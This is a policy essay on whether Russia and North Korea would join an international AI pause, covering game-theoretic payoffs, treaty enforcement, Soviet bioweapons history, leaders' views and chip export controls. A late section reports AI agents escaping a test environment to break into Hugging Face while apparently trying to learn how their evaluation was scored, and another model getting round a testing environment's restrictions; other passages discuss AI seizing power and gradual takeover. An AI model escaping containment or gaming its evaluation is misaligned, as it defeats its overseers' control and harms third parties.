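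In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models secret cheating between two rival powers that have paused AI development. In the example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a secret advance that the rival doesn't discover in time at 3.2. If the rival does discover it in time, it restarts its own programme and the open race resumes. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

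At this level of monitoring, a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for. A coalition that regards a single secret superintelligence as fatal would need much cheaper monitoring or would have to value restraint much more highly.

Gan also finds that deterrence weakens over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat who starts later catches up faster. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it waited two years. In the main example, an agreement remains worth its monitoring costs for about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling them means the agreement never starts. These dates depend on invented values. They also assume that computing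 power doubles every six months, so an agreement that also restricted the supply of chips would last longer.

The decision also depends on how much of a head start a state would get by defecting first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreement designs by how little they increase the first defector's chance of winning if the race resumes. A state far behind the leaders may gain almost nothing from a head start of a few months.

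### Two games, and the beliefs that separate them

The analysis so far has assumed that other states' behaviour is fixed. Game theory deals with cases where each government's best choice depends on what the others do. Two games dominate the debate about AI races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer neither racing to both racing. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table gives one government's payoffs.

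| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The two cases in the table differ only in the second row, which compares racing alone with mutual restraint. If a government does better by racing alone, its promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement. If both governments do better under mutual restraint, each mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back too.

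The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people across cognitive tasks.) They also argue that a lead in AI may not let the winner dominate everyone else, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But mutual restraint also has a payoff of 3, so a government never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races. Their case therefore depends heavily on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

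*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same arithmetic as the 9.1% threshold to work out how dangerous AI must be before the dilemma becomes an assurance game. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the shift happens at a 10% risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, likewise treats the race as a trust dilemma, using the example of a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control.

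The choice also depends on how much a country gains by being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares what a country gains by speeding up alone with the shared harm from the extra danger. Suppose two equally matched countries each have a 50% chance of being first, and speeding up alone raises one country's chance to 70%. If finishing first is worth 80 points more than finishing second, speeding up alone is worth 16 points (20% of 80). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 16 points and an assurance game if it is above.

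In the LessWrong post's model, by contrast, how bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a pause means that nobody builds and a state that races alone has no competitor to fear. Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will develop AGI even if both countries go slowly. The fear of coming second would therefore persist under a temporary slowdown but not under a lasting ban.

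*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines how the incentive to build AI systems that design better successors depends on whether a second project adds to the danger. In its model, each of two players gains 1 from starting a project, and a single project does the same expected damage to both players. If two projects do twice the damage of one, damage of 0.75 per project produces a prisoner's dilemma, while damage of 1.5 makes starting a mistake whatever the other player does. If a second project adds no damage, the same figure of 1.5 produces an assurance game, because a player whose rival has already started suffers no further damage by starting too.

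Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles, the other may as well enjoy some too. Both lighting candles is a stable but foolish outcome, and Conitzer suggests people might reach it by habit, having always lit smaller candles safely.

Most of these models treat the players as equals, which does not fit Russia or North Korea. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a leader and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. In the case where the winner gets everything and the stronger side usually wins, its formulas imply that two equal rivals can sustain a joint pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 90% of the time, the laggard will not join a pause until catastrophe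 is about 3.7 times as bad. The laggard is tempted to race because its chance of winning rises from 10% to 33% when only the leader pauses. When catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

This model is a simple version of the holdout problem. But it assumes that racing brings no cost or penalty for a state that is behind, so even a state with almost no chance of winning still races if it doesn't fear catastrophe enough. Any real cost or penalty would make the states furthest behind give up first.

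Repeated dealings can help too, since a state that expects to meet its rivals again has more to lose by cheating. Abraham and colleagues point out that this effect is limited because building AGI would end the repeated game. In their model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime.

### Treaties without an enforcer

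No world government exists to force states to keep treaties. The economist Scott Barrett studies self-enforcing treaties, in which no member gains by leaving or cheating and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such treaties could achieve little when many countries shared a resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he proved for one kind of many-player prisoner's dilemma that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, even three countries can be too many, or as many as 200 can sustain it.

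Punishment is hard to make credible. Countries that punish a polluter by polluting more hurt themselves, and the more countries are cooperating, the more they give up by stopping. Likewise, if the United States and China believed that superintelligence endangered everyone, they would be unlikely to resume building it just because North Korea refused to join, though either might resume if the other did. In Gan's example, restarting after a rival cheats recovers strategic value worth 1.2 at an added cost of 0.8, so the threat is believable. Restarting in response to a distant holdout would recover little, so the coalition would need other penalties that its members were willing to carry out.

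Barrett (2005), in *The theory of international environmental agreements*, separates enforcing participation from enforcing compliance, and examines side payments, links to other issues and trade restrictions. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), Barrett argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce cooperation, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Changing states' incentives so that they face a coordination problem, such as an assurance game, may therefore work better than punishing them for building. In an assurance game, every state that credibly holds back gives the remaining ones more reason to follow, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the last state outside benefits from the safety created by the others' restraint and still wants to build.

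If Russia saw AI as an assurance game, proof that the United States and China were complying with the limits would itself be an incentive to join. The two leading powers would then have to accept inspections as well as demand them of others.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Inspection can reveal information that makes an attack more attractive, a risk that none of these models includes. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal must make a state's weapons work transparent enough that secret arming would not be worthwhile. It must also be secure, so that inspectors do not learn so much that the other side would rather attack the state than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn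 only whether the state was cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. It prolonged suspicion and contributed to the invasion of 2003, which was worse for both sides than a verified deal.

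Agreements have been easier to reach where outsiders could check compliance without entering the country. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in rare cases where inspections seemed to expose little else, such as under the 1987 treaty that banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

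The trade-off is worst for closed states whose restricted equipment is kept near military secrets, and North Korea fits almost all of that description. The trade-off is milder for Russia's largest known AI developers, which are civilian companies, but not for Russia's military data centres.

AI may be particularly hard to cover with arms control. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and inspections could expose both military weaknesses and industrial secrets. This is less of a problem for a training cap, because inspectors could start by counting chips, although checking what the chips compute would expose more. Better technology won't necessarily solve the problem,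 because tools for checking compliance can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns.

In the formula, exposure to spying reduces B. If inspections threaten a regime more than membership helps it, B is negative, and the government prefers to stay outside even if it does not want to build anything.

### Where the model can mislead

The formula treats a government as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note the same weakness in their own model, since politicians also play "nested games" at home, such as trying to win the next election. Officials who value trade may want to join an agreement while the people running a military laboratory want to continue their work. A president's calculation is also a poor guide to a secret programme that the president does not fully control. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that Moscow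 had run a biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty and ordered it to end, but British and American officials still doubted that the military had fully obeyed.

It also assumes that the government knows the odds, which nobody does. Conitzer argues that researchers still lack a clear framework for predicting what self-improving AI would do. Modest changes in belief can reverse the decision. If L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the 9.1% threshold falls to 1%, and if L is 100, it rises to 50%. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether rulers believe that AI is dangerous at all. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share the same estimates, but a holdout is likely to disagree with the coalition about the danger.

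Such errors are more dangerous when many governments are able to build, because the most optimistic one will go ahead even if the others hold back. If ten capable governments each had an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one did so would be about 65%. Few governments are capable today, but the number will grow if the necessary computing power becomes cheaper.

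Finally, the ruler's losses may differ from the country's. Sanctions can impoverish a population while the leadership keeps its imported goods, so S can be smaller for the ruler than for the country. L may be smaller too. A dictator who expects to be killed if the regime falls, and who cares little about anyone else, would count only their own life as a loss in an AI catastrophe. If that loss equals the gain from securing the regime, and there are no other costs, the tolerated risk is 50%. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a leader might also hope superintelligence will arrive in time to prevent their death from old age.

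Self-interest can also favour restraint. A ruler whose power depends on controlling everything in the country may be especially reluctant to build a system that could escape control.

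## Fear of losing control of AI as a reason for restraint

A ruler who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it, even in a laboratory that no inspector could find. Fear of AI could therefore restrain a government that expects to cheat undetected, while sanctions and trade benefits cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this fear would win over even hostile states. They make the case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

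### The shared-danger argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers want to stay alive.
2. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.
3. Rulers can come to believe this.
4. A ruler's own restraint lowers the risk.

If all four are true, a ruler will hold back and want everyone else to do the same, even without goodwill toward other countries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a ruler to be desperate to sign a treaty and help enforce it. Most arms treaties require a government to give up something that would help it against its enemies, but this one would restrict a technology that would kill its owner too.

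Whether fear of losing control restrains a state depends heavily on the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try building AI if it had a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. By the arithmetic of the previous section, and ignoring other drawbacks, that gamble appeals to any ruler who thinks death is less than 19 times as bad as victory is good. If the odds were reversed, victory would have to be more than 19 times as good as death is bad, and hardly anyone would take the bet.

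Yudkowsky and Soares think the true odds are even worse, and call building superintelligence "global suicide". One of their main reasons is that AI models are "grown, not crafted", a phrase from their book quoted in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they do not write its goals directly and cannot reliably identify them afterwards.

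Many AI researchers are less pessimistic. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed several thousand of them in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a state might gamble at those odds, so a ruler who asked a typical expert in 2023 could have found the risk low enough to justify going ahead. Opinions may have changed since then.

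The dispute may also be impossible to settle in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can get decisive evidence about how hard it is to control very capable AI until such systems exist. Rulers would have to accept the second premise based on theory and experiments with weaker models.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "Not if they understand the threat." If understanding the threat means accepting that superintelligence is almost certain death, their answer is nearly true by definition. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether world leaders will come to believe this. If a ruler never does, their fallback is for the powers that fear superintelligence to threaten force. Their example of such a coalition includes Russia, so they treat Russia as likely to be persuaded.

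### What North Korea's nuclear weapons show

Yudkowsky and Soares use North Korea to support the first premise. Its leaders flouted international law to build nuclear weapons but have never used them against an enemy, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to an understanding that nobody wins a nuclear war. They write that governments sometimes take great risks, but "they don't actively pursue their own destruction".

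North Korea's record suggests that its rulers want to survive. But a nuclear warhead does no damage until someone fires it, so its owner can keep it for decades and benefit from the fear it inspires. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be dangerous as soon as it was running, whatever its owner intended. A government that shared their view would see building it as equivalent to firing the warhead, while one that didn't would see it as acquiring a powerful new weapon. North Korea went ahead when it faced that choice with nuclear weapons.

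North Korea built nuclear weapons largely because its leaders thought they would be safer with them. The wish to survive can therefore push a ruler either toward restraint or toward building a dangerous technology. If Kim Jong Un believed that a superintelligence would obey him, the same wish to survive that stops him from firing his missiles would be a reason to build it.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to fear than superintelligence is. People knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and hundreds of later tests removed any doubt that the weapons worked. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a comparable demonstration of superintelligence would kill everyone, so it could not serve as a warning.

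### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are a closer analogy for AI because they too can escape their makers' control. Cultivating plague or smallpox endangers a government's own scientists and citizens, and a 1972 treaty committed both the Soviet Union and its rivals to stop. The Soviet Union continued anyway, so the shared danger and the shared ban were not enough to restrain it.

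The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that Soviet leaders had decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to start a much larger weapons programme based on genetic engineering. They were therefore planning to violate the convention before they signed it.

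The programme became the largest of its kind in history. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. Estimates of its peak workforce range from 25,000 to 60,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States, recalls in *Biohazard* stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and foreign governments learned the programme's full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

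Soviet officials knew that this work could kill their own people. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military laboratory, unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow to report on a vaccine. He infected two others there, and all three died. The authorities decided that the laboratory endangered Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake.

In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing research ship. Zilinskas dates the infection to 1972 and reports five deaths in the resulting outbreak, while The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* gives 1971 and three deaths.

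The worst known accident happened in 1979 in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Officials blamed contaminated meat. When the United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the state news agency TASS replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The authorities closed the Sverdlovsk plant and moved production to Kazakhstan.

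In 1937 and again in 1979, the Soviet government responded to deaths by moving its biological weapons work farther from big cities and continuing it. It treated the danger as manageable with distance, secrecy and vaccines. A ruler who feared an AI accident might likewise isolate the laboratory and continue the work.

### Why Soviet leaders did not believe the American ban

The fourth premise, that a ruler's own restraint lowers the risk, is plausible to a ruler only if he or she believes that rivals are also restraining themselves. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile in front of American and foreign journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes. He complained afterwards that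 the visit had been superficial.

Zilinskas and the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg later interviewed former scientists from the Soviet programme. All those who had worked in its secret laboratories had attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The two think this false belief may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

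The United States had encouraged the mistake with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists summarises their findings in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A coalition that wants others to believe in its AI limit would have to avoid such deception, even if its intelligence agencies saw an advantage in making a rival waste money.

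Suspicion was probably not the only motive. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told the people below them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not definitively establish why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it planned to use them against.

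The most influential advocate of the new programme was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and apparently concluded that the army was the quickest source of money. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed agreed that he had done more than anyone to win political backing.

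The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was frightened of nuclear war. A senior general recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to decide in an exercise whether to use nuclear weapons. But he did not rein in the arms programmes, because he disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to the defence ministry, which kept building weapons. Similarly, even if a ruler is terrified of AI, the officials who run the state's AI projects may not be.

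The comparison is imperfect because an anthrax leak could kill hundreds or thousands of Soviet citizens but did not threaten the human species, and most of the population had been vaccinated against smallpox. Soviet leaders therefore never faced a choice where continuing would almost certainly kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that their argument applies only to that kind of choice.

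Doubt about the weapons' usefulness was another possible reason to stop, besides fear. The Soviet high command considered ending its older biological weapons programme in the late 1960s because the work was producing so little, and American officials had doubted that the weapons were militarily useful. It may likewise be easier to persuade rulers that a superintelligence would not obey them than that it would kill them. That is a weaker claim than the second premise, but it would still give rulers a reason not to build a superintelligence as a weapon.

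### What Russian, Chinese and North Korean leaders seem to believe

No public evidence suggests that Russia's leaders regard superintelligence as almost certain death. Vladimir Putin has been fascinated for years by the power AI could bring. *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalls his best-known remark on the subject, from 2017, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. At Sber's AI conference in November 2026, he acknowledged that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy, as RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026) reported. But according to RT, he also said that it could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, including for the military. He seems to expect AI to remain under control.

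In August Putin asked a student in Novosibirsk what threats AI might pose. The student answered that the president had nothing to fear, and Putin replied that he had never been afraid of anything. Vesti reported the exchange under the headline *Путин заявил, что не боится угроз в сфере ИИ* ("Putin said he is not afraid of AI threats", 2026), but banter at a televised meeting is weak evidence of what he believes.

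Russian scientists disagree about the danger. Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University in St Petersburg argued in December that leading developers' fears have no serious basis. Even if a neural network's reasoning becomes too complicated for people to follow, he said, they will not necessarily lose control of its behaviour (Lenta.ru's *В России оценили риски утраты контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026)). He has a point, since passengers can direct a taxi without understanding its engine. But his argument is weaker if the system can also hide what it is doing.

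The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences was more worried. He told Sputnik's Serbian service in September that people would find AI increasingly hard to control, and proposed using another AI model to control it. Some Western safety researchers hope to do something similar. His proposal suggests that a person can accept much of MIRI's diagnosis and still conclude that the remedy is more AI. Dmitry Medvedev took a similar view, in that he was alarmed about AI disasters but doubted that AI would cause extinction.

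Chinese officials have taken loss of control more seriously. In a September 2024 safety framework, they said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website discussed threats to human survival. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must "always remain under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this history. In a third version of the framework, published in September 2026, regulators described AI's progress as self-accelerating and called for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control.

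None of this has led China to stop developing AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks" their American competitors describe. Chinese leaders seem to consider a disaster possible but treat it as one danger to manage among others, and rulers who hold that view will regulate AI long before they agree to give it up.

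China's documents could still matter to the holdouts. Russian and North Korean officials can easily dismiss a warning from an American company that is ahead in the race, but that would be harder if China had the same concerns and was restricting its own companies.

There is very little evidence of how North Korea's leadership views this risk. Kim's reported remarks on AI concern drones and the modernisation of his armed forces. They do not show whether he has considered that an advanced system might disobey him, or whether anyone around him would dare to raise the possibility.

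### Fears that fall short of extinction

Rulers may have other reasons to be wary of AI, even if they don't expect it to cause human extinction. The most promising for a coalition is fear of losing political control. Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in maintaining order creates a chance to cooperate on AI risks, though that chance is shrinking. China already has guidelines for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under these guidelines, developers should make sure they can detect and stop improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

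A ruler could lose power even if every AI system followed its instructions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of possible catastrophes includes a gradual takeover, in which competition drives people to delegate more and more decisions to AI until society no longer depends on human control. An autocrat might notice this sooner than a democratic leader, because officials who get their information and orders from an AI may stop depending on the autocrat.

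However, this fear is strongest where AI is widely used. It gives a ruler good reason to restrict chatbots, keep humans in charge of important decisions and forbid ministries from buying systems they do not understand. It gives much less reason to shut down a small, isolated research project whose results only the ruler would see. SecurityLab's *Тупиковый, мрачный и антигуманный* (2026) reported that Putin warned of a "digital totalitarianism" brought about by AI at the Valdai meeting in October. Such concerns are about how people use AI, and a government can act on them without capping the training of new models.

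Fear of accidents could lead rulers to support a cap if they believed that larger models caused worse accidents. It could equally lead them to choose better testing, or remote laboratories like the Soviet Union's. Governments that depend on a technology usually try to make it safer before they consider giving it up. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, for example, the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same design and kept most of them running.

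Fear of dependence mostly works against a coalition seeking limits on AI. Lenta.ru's *Путин предупредил о связанных с искусственным интеллектом рисках* (2026) reported that Putin used his November warning about someone pressing a button to argue for building sovereign Russian models. The warning is equally an argument against foreign monitors who could pause a training run.

A cap on the leading countries could ease this fear somewhat, because Russian developers would stop falling further behind. But the coalition would also have to let Russia run existing models on its own computers, where no foreign supplier could switch them off.

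### What might change rulers' minds

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the clearest public demonstration so far that AI systems can do serious damage their developers did not intend. The following month, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British testing environment, so the problem was not confined to American models.

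These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they are much weaker evidence that AI would kill everyone. Hugging Face survived and investigated the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. A pessimist would see capable machines causing harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, roughly as MIRI predicts, while an optimist would see a badly secured test that engineers can fix.

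Many people drew lessons unrelated to restraint. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the attack because leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to help. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue concluded that defenders everywhere needed more powerful models without restrictions. ChinaTechNews.com's *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) described the affair as another boost for Chinese open-source AI. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned about advanced American models, but his concern was the danger to China's critical infrastructure.

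An alarming demonstration of AI can also make states want the capability it reveals. If AI agents can break into a well-defended company by accident, an intelligence service may wonder what they could do when directed to attack. This would obviously interest North Korea, whose hackers help to fund the state. In the earlier formula, an incident may lower a ruler's estimate of *c*, the chance of keeping control, while raising *G*, the gain if control holds.

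Something similar happened with biological weapons. The American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book about such weapons soon after the Second World War. He meant the book as a warning, but it helped convince Soviet leaders that the weapons would be useful. Some scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas considered Rosebury's work the main reason Moscow strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

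A coalition would therefore do better to publicise failures of control than feats of hacking. The most convincing tests would be ones a government's own scientists could repeat. Russian researchers could take an open Chinese model, train it to follow certain rules, and see whether it broke them when breaking them brought an advantage. If models kept obeying the rules in careful tests, rulers would have good reason to doubt the second premise. But a weak model's misbehaviour would not prove that a much stronger one would be impossible to control.

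Somebody would still have to explain such results to the ruler. Ovchinnikov's career shows that a scientist with access to the leadership may use that access to win money for a larger programme. Secrecy makes this more likely. Very few Soviet officials were allowed to know about the biological weapons programme, so almost nobody outside it could object.

Other advisers have argued for restraint. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped arrange for American scientists to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, while Moscow was observing a moratorium on testing. Velikhov had a receptive leader and cooperative foreign colleagues, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 because the United States had never stopped.

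Scientific exchanges on AI could begin at little cost before any treaty. Russia has researchers who could follow the technical arguments, and the disagreement between the academy's president and Kugaevskikh suggests that their views are not yet fixed. North Korea would be much harder to reach. Its scientists have worked with colleagues in China, who may be the only outsiders able to discuss the subject with them regularly. Outsiders could not tell whether anything the North Korean scientists learned had reached Kim, so a coalition could not safely assume that it had.

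## Denying advanced chips and detecting hidden programmes

A coalition can try to deny Kim Jong Un the means to build AI even if it cannot find out what he believes about it. Denial does not require persuasion, so it can work even on a ruler who does not fear AI and wants nothing from the coalition. In the formula introduced earlier, denial lowers *p*, the chance of finishing the system before someone stops the project, and a low *p* makes every other incentive more effective.

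As the earlier example showed, a modest penalty can deter a state that will probably fail but hardly affects a front-runner. Halving a government's chance of success affects its decision as much as doubling the penalties and lost benefits, which helps a coalition whose members are reluctant to impose heavier penalties. Denying chips can also raise *d*, the chance of detection, because smuggling thousands of them involves many people, any of whom might talk.

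### Who controls the chip supply

An AI chip passes through very few companies on its way to a data centre. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's designs. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made using one family of TSMC processes, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run.

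TSMC prints circuits onto silicon by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. These machines produce the light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and they rely on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. A newcomer would have to reproduce what ASML's suppliers make as well as what ASML makes itself.

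The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. Other companies then package the parts together and build them into servers.

MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country joining, because a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. This is very plausible for Russia and North Korea. In 2025 Russian engineers presented a lithography machine for 350-nanometre features, a level that leading chipmakers had reached by the mid-1990s. North Korea is not known to make advanced processors.

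China is the main exception. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, which must print the finest layers in several passes. This slows production and ruins more chips. MIRI describes China's progress in replicating the supply chain as slow, but a Chinese chip could be useful to Russia without matching Nvidia's best. If China joined the agreement and monitored its own factories, holdouts would have no other supplier. Denial would be much less effective if China stayed out or ignored exports to Russia.

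### What the MIRI draft would withhold

Under the draft agreement, members would by default refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment for making them. Members could sell them other advanced chips only with the technical body's authorisation, and the body would track each sale.

Even members would find it hard to buy chipmaking equipment, because the Executive Council would have to approve each sale unanimously. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for many. A state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap the world's annual output so that nobody accumulated a large stockpile.

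Taiwan needs a special arrangement because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI.

Members would have 120 days to find their chip clusters, move them into declared sites and register them. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

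A non-party that cannot buy advanced chips could try to rent them remotely. The MIRI draft would still let a Russian company rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would check that nobody was using them for a banned training run. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It takes the same approach, and both drafts mention a complete ban on remote access as a further option. Without that ban, the system depends on inspectors being able to tell a large training run from ordinary use, even when the customer hides behind several front companies.

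The United States is already trying to close a similar gap. Chinese companies have been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and a rule issued on 16 November restricts chip exports to those sites, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It is aimed at China, which MIRI wants as America's main partner in enforcing denial.

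MIRI would also try to keep skilled people from helping holdouts. Member states would forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere in the world, including by funding or teaching it, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. That would make these developers more expensive for a holdout to hire.

### How well export controls work now

Western governments already forbid the sale of leading AI chips to Russia and North Korea, and the United States restricts sales to China, but many chips still get through. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never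 acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

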